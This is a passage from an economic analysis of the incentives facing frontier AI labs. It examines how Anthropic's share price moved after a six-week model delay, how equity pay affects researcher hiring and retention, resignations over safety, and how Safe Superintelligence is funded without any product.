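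Staying private may not leave a company freer to hold back. Large private investors can attach conditions to their money, as SoftBank and Amazon did. Thousands of small shareholders can't negotiate like that, but they can sell, and a listed company's employees and directors see the effect on the share price every day.

A private company is not completely sheltered from the stock market either. On 4 December, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target. Investors could not sell OpenAI's shares on an exchange, but they could sell those of its suppliers. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, and the chip makers AMD and Broadcom also dropped sharply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue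 worries* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 2.4 percent. Weak employment figures and Nvidia's legal troubles also contributed to the fall. Even so, investors seem to have reacted badly to a revenue shortfall at a company that had not given up revenue for safety.

### The share price from day to day

On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and fell to around $97 within half an hour, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The next day they traded about 10 percent lower, and by the following Wednesday they were just below the offer price.

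The table shows the main prices. The closing prices for 25 and 27 November are calculated from the percentage gains that news outlets reported for the next two sessions, and the valuations assume a constant number of shares.

| Time | Share price | Fully diluted valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.5tn |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0tn |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.8tn |
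| Close, 25 November | about $82.80 | $1.5tn |
| Close, 27 November | about $91.90 | $1.7tn |
| First trade, 30 November | $96.63 | $1.7tn |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $1.9tn |
| Close, 2 December | $111.78 | $2.0tn |
| Early afternoon, 3 December | $119.68 | $2.2tn |

Reports of the rise on 30 November differ because journalists looked at the price at different times. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened, but the first trade was 5.2 percent above the previous close. The gain was 8.9 percent about a quarter of an hour later and 11.4 percent by early afternoon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) calls that afternoon price, $102.32, the close, but the article appeared more than two hours before trading ended. The shares finished the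 day 15.86 percent higher.

Anthropic's shares opened at $106.65 on 2 December, almost exactly where they had closed on 30 November, and ended the day at $111.78, 5 percent above the 30 November close. The Nasdaq Composite rose by less than 1 percent over the same two days. Anthropic was again worth about $2 trillion, the valuation it had reportedly wanted before Amodei called for pacing. If his essay had lowered the price at all, other news had made up for it by then.

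### The part of the rise that the market does not explain

Economists use event studies to estimate how a piece of news affected a share price. They compare the share's actual return with the return that the market's movement that day would lead them to expect. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the share's return on the day, M is the whole market's return, β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move. Economists normally estimate α and β from a hundred or more earlier trading days.

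Anthropic's trading record was too short to estimate α and β, so the calculation has to use plausible values instead. If α is zero and β is 1, the shares normally rise 1 percent when the market does. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 percent on 30 November, which leaves an abnormal return of 14.4 percentage points. A young and risky company probably has a higher β, but even with a β of 3, the abnormal return is 11.5 points. The market alone would explain the rise only if β were about 11.

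Many companies in the Nasdaq have little to do with AI, so AI companies and their suppliers are also a useful comparison for Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) gives that day's gains for ten makers of chips, data storage and optical equipment. The gains ranged from 0.8 percent for AMD to 10.6 percent for Seagate and averaged 6.1 percent. Alphabet, which owns Google and trains its own frontier models, rose 7.35 percent.

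| Comparison | Expected rise on 30 November | Abnormal return (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite, β of 1 | 1.45% | 14.4 |
| Nasdaq Composite, β of 3 | 4.35% | 11.5 |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor index | 2.74% | 13.1 |
| Average of the ten suppliers | 6.11% | 9.8 |
| Alphabet | 7.35% | 8.5 |

The last two rows probably make the abnormal return too small. Journalists tend to mention the shares that moved most, which raises the average for the ten suppliers. Alphabet had good news of its own that day, when the investment bank Jefferies ranked Alphabet's latest model among the best, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, so it is worth more when Anthropic's shares rise. Under each comparison, more than half of Anthropic's rise remains unexplained.

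But Anthropic's shares could also move a long way in a day for other reasons. On 27 November, the previous session, Anthropic had made no announcement about a delay. Its shares gained 10.98 percent that day and the Nasdaq Composite gained 2.31 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The same calculation gives an abnormal return of 8.7 points with a β of 1, or about 4 points with a β of 3.

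### Why six trading days are too few

Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement. Those six closing prices give five daily returns from which to estimate α, β and the usual size of the movements that the market doesn't explain.

A standard deviation, or typical size, of 6 percentage points a day is a modest assumption for those unexplained movements, since the shares moved by about 10 percent on at least two of the five days. Based on 200 earlier returns, an economist would then call an abnormal return statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level if it was larger than about 12 points. Most of the figures in the table would be close to that threshold, and some would exceed it.

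There are only five returns, and estimating α and β in effect uses up two of them, so the abnormal return would have to be larger than about 21 points. None of the figures is close to that. A 16 percent rise is large for most stocks, but nobody yet knows how much Anthropic's stock normally moves.

A new share's first days of trading are also a poor guide to its later behaviour. Early buyers sell for a quick profit, and investors haven't yet agreed on what the company is worth. Funds that copy a stock index have to buy the shares once the company joins the index, whatever it has just announced. The research firm Intropic estimated that such funds could buy up to 30 percent of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, according to The Korea Times. This presumably means 30 percent of the shares available to trade, because Anthropic sold less than a tenth of the company in the IPO. Investors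 who expect those purchases could push up the price on any day in late November.

By the middle of 2027, economists will be able to estimate β from a long run of later returns and apply it to 30 November, although the stock may be less volatile by then than it was in its second week. They still won't be able to separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of everything else investors learned that day.

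### Other reasons to buy the shares that Monday

One rumour came from Jukan, who posts leaks about the technology industry and wrote that Anthropic's November sales were better than expected. The analyst Jeff Pu predicted that annualised revenue would rise about 10 percent that month, from $81 billion at the end of October. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), published minutes after the market opened, gives these reports as background to the rise and does not mention the delay. Slower growth had worried investors before the listing, so a sign that growth had picked up could easily have raised the price by several percent.

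Over the weekend, there were also rumours in the industry that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, which alarmed many people there about the security of the internet. Amodei wrote on Monday that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. This might have relieved investors who had feared an accident, a government order or a much longer stop.

The other shares that moved that day only weakly support the idea of relief. Cryptocurrency relies on encryption for its security, so companies that depend on it should have recovered if people had stopped worrying, but most of those that EconoTimes lists fell 2 to 3 percent. The cybersecurity companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 10 percent and 8 percent, as one might expect if investors thought customers would soon need new protection.

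The pattern was stronger on 3 December, the day after Anthropic and other technology companies called for faster adoption of new encryption standards. Anthropic's shares reached a record high, Palo Alto Networks was up 17 percent around midday and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was down 8.5 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Anthropic had announced no new delay, and some investors were probably buying its shares because the discoveries made its models look more powerful, not because it had shown restraint. The published results were theoretical and did not break any encryption in use.

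AI shares were also recovering from the November sell-off. The comparison with Alphabet and the ten suppliers suggests that this recovery could explain up to about half of Anthropic's gain on 30 November. It could also explain much of the gain on 27 November.

Some investors may still have approved of the delay, even if they didn't care about safety for its own sake. Amodei wanted the time partly to make the model's weights harder to steal, which shareholders could welcome because the weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets. Investors may also have liked his proposal for a legal limit on how quickly any company can use new models to build their successors, because it would slow Anthropic's rivals as well.

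The price movements that day are consistent with a mixture of causes. The essay was already out when trading began, and the shares opened 5.2 percent above the previous close. They then gained another 10 percent by the close. Some investors may have needed a few hours to absorb a long essay, but when news is simple and clearly good for a company, most of the gain usually comes sooner. The analyst Dan Ives pointed to Anthropic's rapid revenue growth and predicted that day that the shares would reach $120 by the end of the year, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

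### What a six-week delay should cost

Investors may have thought the delay would cost very little. Suppose all of Anthropic's future profits arrive six weeks late and investors want a return of 15 percent a year, the invented figure used earlier for company B. The company is then worth 1.6 percent less, a loss of roughly $20 billion from its market value of about $1.2 trillion before the announcement. By comparison, the rise in the shares that day added about $190 billion.

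The true cost could be even smaller. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Customers might still wait the full six weeks for the new model, but if profits were also delayed by only three days, the loss would be about $1.4 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value. Anthropic might also be able to sell some of the computing capacity it would otherwise have used for training.

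The loss could also be larger. If rivals released better models during the delay, some customers would leave, and Anthropic might not win them all back. Amodei also announced that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to work such as alignment and security, which could slow it down for much longer than six weeks. If all this reduced the company's value by 5 percent, the loss would be about $60 billion, which is still smaller than the assumed unexplained movement in the share price on an ordinary day.

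The 16 percent rise is therefore weak evidence about whether the delay lowered the share price. Good news about revenue could have added 18 percent while the delay took away 2, and the shares would have closed at about the same price. It is unlikely, however, that shareholders panicked. If they had thought that a six-week delay threatened the company's future, they would probably have sold heavily that morning, and no rumour about November's sales could have hidden it.

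Anthropic could also risk annoying its shareholders because it had just raised $119.5 billion and did not have to give any of it back if the share price fell. Together with the cash and credit it had at the end of September, this came to almost four times what it owed under its main commitments for the following year. A delay announced in October, before the sale, would have been a harder test, because a lower price would then have meant raising less money or diluting existing shareholders more. Investors might be less tolerant of a delay by a lab that was about to run out of cash.

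Giving up a product line would eliminate revenue rather than postpone it. A science-only Anthropic that kept its coding products would lose at least a quarter of its revenue. If its valuation fell in proportion, the abnormal return would exceed even the 21-point threshold, so a single day's trading might be enough to detect it. Anthropic kept selling its existing models throughout the delay, and its shareholders have not yet had to react to such a loss.

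## How pay, equity and mission move researchers

Researchers at frontier labs receive much of their pay in shares, so a decision that lowers a lab's valuation also lowers the value of their pay. Unlike other shareholders, they can respond by taking their skills to a rival. A lab that gives up revenue may therefore struggle to keep the people who build its models, even if its investors are patient. But some researchers accept lower pay for work they believe in, and a lab known for restraint may be able to hire them for less.

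### What a share grant is worth

In the invented example, company A sells to everyone and is worth $750 billion, while company B has a fifth of A's revenue and is worth $150 billion. An equity grant of 0.01 percent is worth $75 million at A and $15 million at B. B could match A by granting 0.05 percent, but giving 1,000 researchers $75 million each would take half of B's equity, compared with 10 percent of A's.

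The gap grows as the companies raise money, because each sale of new shares dilutes existing shareholders, including employees. After the three funding rounds in the example, the grant at A is worth about $64 million and the grant at B is worth less than $8 million.

B could instead pay each researcher the original $60 million difference in cash, or $15 million a year over four years. For a team of 100, that comes to $1.5 billion a year, or 15 percent of B's revenue, which B might just be able to afford. For 1,000 researchers, it would exceed B's entire revenue.

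Recruits also care about how much their shares will grow in value. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion at its listing in November. Even after dilution from new shares sold to investors, shares granted in February were worth roughly three and a half times as much by the listing. A recruit who expects growth like that will accept a small grant. A lab that has just given up most of its products will find it hard to convince recruits that its shares will grow that much.

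Revenue also pays for the compute researchers need to test their ideas. In the example, B raises as much money as A, so its researchers could have as much compute, but dilution shrinks their stakes. If B raised half as much in each round, their stakes would shrink less, but they would have much less compute, which would limit their research unless B's narrower purpose let them do good work with smaller models.

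### Cash offers and hired teams

Some companies competing for researchers do not depend on revenue from AI. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2025 it spent some of that money on staff for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. In June of that year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often personally approached researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop.

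Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automated compilation of public reports, lists 41 direct moves between seven frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Meta gained 24 of these researchers. Thirteen arrived in June 2025, including OpenAI's entire three-person Zurich office, and Daniel Gross came from Safe Superintelligence that summer. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion over several years, but joined the company in October 2025. Meta disputed the figure. In 2026, more of the moves were to OpenAI and Anthropic.

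Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and he said employees were staying anyway. Matching would also have been expensive. If a lab pays one person $100 million to stay, a hundred colleagues of similar ability can reasonably ask for the same, and paying them would cost another $10 billion.

A rich company can also hire a start-up's leaders and much of its team without buying the start-up, a deal known as an acqui-hire. In 2024 Microsoft did this with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. Each also paid to license the start-up's technology, which gave the start-up's investors some money back. Press reports put the payments at about $650 million for Inflection and $2.7 billion for Character.AI. None of the three start-ups had given up revenue for safety, but all had found it hard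 to compete with companies that could spend far more on compute. Company B would be vulnerable in the same way. If its researchers are worth more to A than its sales are to its own investors, those investors may be glad to take a licence fee and let the team leave.

Researchers hired at such prices may still leave. Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the Character.AI founders whom Google brought back in 2024, left for OpenAI in June 2026. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, has also lost researchers despite having raised more than a billion dollars. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) counts six who left for other labs, including four who went to OpenAI.

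### Who keeps their researchers

Famous departures are a poor guide to what most researchers do. In broader data, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic more often than the reverse, by 8 to 1, and from DeepMind to Anthropic by almost 11 to 1.

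The newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company whose analysis Nolan describes. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left. OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, and a quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic.

The table shows how each dataset was compiled and what it leaves out.

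| Dataset | Material | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SignalFire, May 2025 | Public LinkedIn profiles, on which people enter their own job dates | Newer labs such as xAI and DeepSeek, and any separate figure for Meta's AI staff |
| Zeki Data, August 2026 | Public information on 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff at 10 companies | Managers, executives, and staff about whom little is public |
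| Keenable, August 2026 | Publicly reported moves between seven labs | Almost everyone the press does not write about |

SignalFire's retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so they don't show how staff hired later responded to Meta's offers. Anthropic was also small then. Assuming it hired 150 people in that period, chance alone could easily move its retention rate by 3 percentage points, so its lead over DeepMind may be due to chance. Its lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. Some DeepMind staff may also have stayed because of strict noncompete terms, which Fortune (2025) lists among the ways companies keep researchers.

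The ratios for movement between labs are harder to interpret because SignalFire does not say whether it adjusted them for the size of each company. If one lab has five times as many engineers as another, and every engineer is equally likely to switch, five will move to the smaller lab for each one who moves the other way. SignalFire (2026) published no new figures of this sort, but it found that 9.2 percent of staff at six frontier labs work in recruiting and human resources, a higher share than at large technology companies. At a company of Anthropic's size, that would be nearly 500 people.

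Keenable's two lists are the least reliable. They cover almost exactly the same period, but one has 41 moves and the other 14. Even 41 people are 0.2 percent of the number Zeki tracks.

Zeki's ratios partly reflect growth, because a company that doubles in size has many arrivals for every departure. Its growth figures can be used to correct for this. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 97 percent at OpenAI. If Anthropic starts a year with 100 of these staff, it ends with 252. With 22 arrivals for every departure, it gains 21 people for each one who leaves, so about 7 must have left. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 departures. As a share of average staff during the year, the loss is roughly 4 percent at Anthropic and 14 percent at OpenAI. These are rough estimates, because the growth rates cover a longer period than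 the ratios. But SignalFire's older figures also imply a lower yearly loss at Anthropic, about 11 percent compared with 18 percent at OpenAI.

Anthropic seems to retain its researchers unusually well. It is impossible to tell from the data whether they stay for the mission or the money, because Anthropic had both the strongest reputation for safety of any lab and shares that were rising rapidly in value. Early in 2025 investors valued the company at a little over $60 billion. An employee with a $5 million stake who turned down Meta that summer might have had something like $100 million by the listing, even after considerable dilution. That is about as much as Meta's most famous bonus, though nobody could have been sure of the gain in advance.

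A better test would be a lab that kept its safety reputation while its valuation stagnated. No frontier lab has yet provided one.

### Pay that people give up for work they value

Departures from DeepMind suggest that commercial success can also drive researchers away. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people left because of cash offers from rivals, the chance to own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they listed, low morale, and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Nolan also heard that the lab had become less appealing as Google reorganised it around Gemini, its general-purpose model. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then had to build products. DeepMind also introduced a stricter review of papers and a six-month embargo on some of them, so that competitors could not use its findings. Zeki's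 founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the departures coincided with these rules.

Economists have tried to measure what the freedom to publish is worth to scientists. The difficulty is that the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so a simple comparison of jobs makes freedom look free. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this by studying biologists who were finishing postdoctoral positions and had several job offers each. In simplified form, the method fits the equation

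log w = a + b × S

Here w is the salary in an offer, S is 1 if the employer lets its scientists publish and 0 if it does not, and a is a number specific to each scientist. Because a is the same in all of one person's offers, it accounts for differences in ability between scientists, and b measures how much less the same person would earn by choosing an employer that allows publishing. Stern found that such employers offered about 25 percent less. The result held when he left out offers from universities, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

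A 25 percent discount means an employer that forbids publishing has to pay a third more for the same scientist. Scientists may value publishing even more than the discount suggests. In her MIT lecture slides *Scientific workforce*, Williams (2015) separates Stern's "preference effect", scientists' taste for recognition and for contact with their field, from the possibility that publishing makes a company's research more productive. If companies share some of that gain with their staff, wages rise, which hides part of the pay that scientists give up to publish.

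Mission can have a similar effect on pay. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu used administrative records to match Swedish workers to their employers. They found that people in more environmentally sustainable sectors earned about 9 percent less, and that the gap was larger for highly skilled workers. These sectors may differ in other ways that affect pay, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of several offers to one person, but it covers far more people and jobs.

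Neither discount comes close to closing the gap between A and B. A researcher who would take 25 percent less to work at B would want about $56 million in shares instead of $75 million, and one who would take 9 percent less would want $68 million. B's grant of 0.01 percent is worth $15 million, so B would need someone willing to give up 80 percent. But the studies measured ordinary salaries, and a person may find it easier to give up most of $75 million than a quarter of a biologist's pay.

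B also does not need to attract the average researcher. A later paper on Stern's question is titled *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, and this difference among scientists matters for recruitment. An average discount of 25 percent can come from a few people who would give up most of their pay and many who would give up nothing. If B needs 500 researchers from Zeki's pool of 20,900, it has to appeal strongly to about 1 in 40.

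Science may be a good field in which to find such researchers. According to Zeki, DeepMind lost ground in language models over the past year but gained it in robotics and in machine learning for science. Still, a science-only lab could not count on such people. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, names 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, went to Anthropic, which earns most of its money from general-purpose models. Two of his colleagues soon followed.

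### Whether recruits spread safety practices

If researchers prefer careful employers, other labs may have to become more careful in order to hire them. Amodei believes this already happens. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice X, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become "much more interested in X", though he doesn't name any practice or company.

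Independent evidence clearly shows that concern about safety brought people to Anthropic, since Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. It is much less clear whether their choice changed anything at a rival. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success in recruiting to researchers' autonomy, flexible work, a culture that welcomes unusual thinkers, and engineers' fondness for Claude. The DeepMind employees mentioned cash, equity, morale and standing in the race. Neither SignalFire nor the DeepMind employees mentioned safety practices. The closest thing to confirmation that rivals responded is that OpenAI and DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but governments were asking for such frameworks at the time.

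A rival that loses candidates can also respond by paying more, as Meta did in 2025, so it has a reason to copy a safety practice only if copying is cheaper than raising pay. Suppose a rival loses ten researchers a year because it lacks some safety practice, and would have to pay each of them an extra $15 million a year to win them back. It should then be willing to spend up to $150 million a year on the practice, which could pay for better filters against misuse or an outside evaluator. At that pay, a six-week delay that cost $4 billion, the high estimate for Anthropic, would be worth copying only if it attracted about 270 researchers.

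Candidates who turn down a cautious lab can also tell it that they wanted more compute, faster releases or a bigger equity grant. Amodei hears mainly from people who accepted, so he may overestimate how often safety decides a candidate's choice. Recruiters at several labs could settle this by publishing the reasons candidates give for refusing offers and the dates on which each lab changed its practices, but none has done so.

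### Resignations on principle

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development.

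Coxon's resignation is more convincing because it cost him money. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and that Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told her, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. His resignation is therefore evidence of what an insider expected rather than of something Anthropic had done.

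David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches before he quit, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he called the company's culture broken and argued that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson objected that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow with the models' abilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

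Five days later, in an open letter to researchers, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies (Bengio 2026, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*). He granted that people inside have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He invited them to join his nonprofit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

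A resignation can put pressure on a company if the person is hard to replace or the publicity hurts the company. A lab that hires 22 researchers for every one who leaves can usually replace any one of them. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, the board gave in within days, but nobody has organised a threat on that scale over safety. Most people who resign on principle therefore have to rely on publicity.

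Coxon's publicity may have had some effect. Four days after his posts, Amodei published his first call for pacing, which included a commitment to outside evaluators. Amodei may already have been writing it, and the Associated Press noted that Anthropic had recently spoken of putting safety before speed when the two conflict. The effect on people who stayed was clearer. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger might have said this anyway, but far fewer people would have noticed.

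The usual argument for staying at an AI lab is that somebody worse will take the job. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feel caught between letting less conscientious people replace them and taking part in enormous harm. Benton left anyway to join METR, a nonprofit evaluator. A researcher who takes knowledge of a lab to an outside evaluator may do more good there than at the lab, provided the lab gives the evaluator real access.

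Fast growth can reduce the proportion of cautious staff more than resignations do. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 40 of them strongly concerned about safety, and grows to 252 in a year, which has been the average growth rate of Anthropic's research and engineering staff. If only a tenth of the newcomers share that concern, the cautious share falls from 40 percent to 22 percent even if nobody resigns. If ten of the original 40 then leave in protest and the lab replaces them with typical newcomers, the share falls to 18 percent. The shares of cautious people are invented, but three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

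Ten resignations could matter much more if those ten people decided whether a model was safe to release. Robinson's job was close to that. If ten people leave a safety team of 20, the team may lose an argument it would otherwise have won, whatever the rest of the company thinks.

The most consequential resignations of this kind led to the founding of Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Their departure took cautious people out of OpenAI and gave it a rival that may have pushed it to improve its safety practices. But it also added another competitor to the race, the outcome Coxon and Bengio most want to avoid. So it matters a great deal whether people who leave go to an evaluator, a nonprofit or a new company that needs revenue of its own.

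### What wealth does to employees

Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth about $232 billion at the offer price of $83, an average of $44 million each, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026). The typical employee probably had much less, since at least 400 early employees had $100 million or more. If the total includes the seven founders, whose stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each, everyone else averaged only about $17.5 million.

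These sums give employees a strong interest in the share price. If a six-week delay lowered Anthropic's value by 1.6 percent, as estimated earlier, a $44 million stake would lose about $700,000, roughly a year's base salary for a senior software engineer at the company. When the shares rose on the day Anthropic announced its delay in November, the same stake gained about $7.7 million. Employees didn't have to choose between caution and money that day, but those who argue for a longer delay next time could lose a large sum if they succeed.

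At Anthropic, Amodei has reportedly expressed concern that such large financial incentives could make it harder to retain people committed to the mission. Fore's *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* reports that the company asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted on an anonymous forum that they would not be happy.

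Such a question probably screens out few people who want the job mainly for the money. Some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get hired, and a coached candidate can guess the right answer. A stricter test would be to offer recruits a choice between more shares and something only a committed person would want, such as the right to give those shares away. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, a matching programme that adds company shares when employees donate theirs. About half of the staff take part, according to Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026). Amodei also tries to influence the staff he already has. He says he spends between a third and 40 percent of his time on the company's culture, including a talk to all employees every two weeks, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*.

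An employee who plans to donate shares still has some reason to care about the share price. A person who plans to give $30 million to fight malaria will have only $15 million to give if the price halves, and may feel worse about that than about losing the money personally. The founders, who have pledged to give away most of their equity, are in the same position. Both may therefore see a cautious decision as expensive if it could lower the share price.

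Anthropic employees cannot yet sell most of their shares. Those who qualified could sell up to 10 percent on the first day of trading, and another 35 percent becomes available after the company reports its results for 2026. According to Huxiu, most ordinary employees must sell through plans set up in advance, with a 60-day wait. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many can neither sell nor donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Until then, an employee who leaves over safety keeps any vested shares but gives up the unvested ones, and the value of everyone's shares depends on what the company does in the meantime.

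Once researchers can sell their shares, their wealth may make restraint easier to accept. A researcher with $1 million in savings would end up almost five times as rich with A's $75 million grant as with B's $15 million, but one who already has $44 million would end up only about twice as rich. The second researcher can afford to choose B, or to take an ordinary salary at an evaluator or a university. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of at most $11 million each. One former employee said the luxury mentioned most often by those who had cashed out was an espresso machine. People who want so little from their next $10 million might give it up for a cause, though they might also stay at the same lab because they enjoy the work.

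Anthropic's wealth could therefore make it harder for the company to keep cautious staff. Those who stay only because of unvested shares will have less reason to stay as the shares vest, and those who leave will be able to fund their own safety work and other people's. A lab that gives up revenue could recruit from this group, since its members no longer need what A can offer, though their fortunes would have come from a company that had kept selling.

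## What happened to companies that gave up products or customers

A lab that gives up revenue could recruit researchers who have already made their money, but it also needs investors. Some AI companies have tried selling nothing, selling only to scientists, or refusing a particular customer. The most useful facts about each are what it gave up, how much money it raised or lost, what happened to its staff, and whether it stuck to its decision.

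### Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple. They promised to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In their announcement, they called SSI "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap" (Hetzner, 2024).

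Investors accepted these terms. In September 2024 SSI, which had ten employees, raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at $32 billion, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). SSI still had no product or revenue in July 2026. That month the chip maker Nvidia made what SSI called a "substantial" investment, enough to give it ten times as much compute within a year, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

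Press reports put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion, but the total SSI has raised is less clear. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites PitchBook's count of $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, which would bring the total to about $12 billion. A month after the deal, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also gave $7 billion, without specifying whether this included Nvidia's money. Even $12 billion would pay for less than four months of compute at the rate Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026.

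SSI's founders have probably kept more of their company than the founders of the invented company B would. If the first two valuations included the new money, and Nvidia paid $5 billion when SSI was worth $32 billion without it, the three rounds sold 20, 6 and 13.5 percent of the company, and the first owners (including any staff with shares) still hold about 65 percent. B's first owners hold 36 percent after three rounds, although B has $10 billion of annual revenue. SSI's first owners kept a larger share because SSI raised much less money relative to its valuation.

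SSI could manage on less partly because it had no customers. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that bigger labs use much of their compute to serve users and spend heavily on product engineers and sales staff, so the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in fundraising. But this advantage may shrink if SSI runs larger experiments, which cost more. It explained the Nvidia deal by saying that its research was now worth scaling.

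The deal also shows that a lab without customers can still depend on a supplier. SSI had mostly used chips from Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is one of SSI's investors. SSI will now use Nvidia's chips, and Globes expects Nvidia to recover its investment through SSI's chip purchases. Nvidia agreed to invest only after a rare look at SSI's secret research, so SSI had to show progress even though it had no sales.

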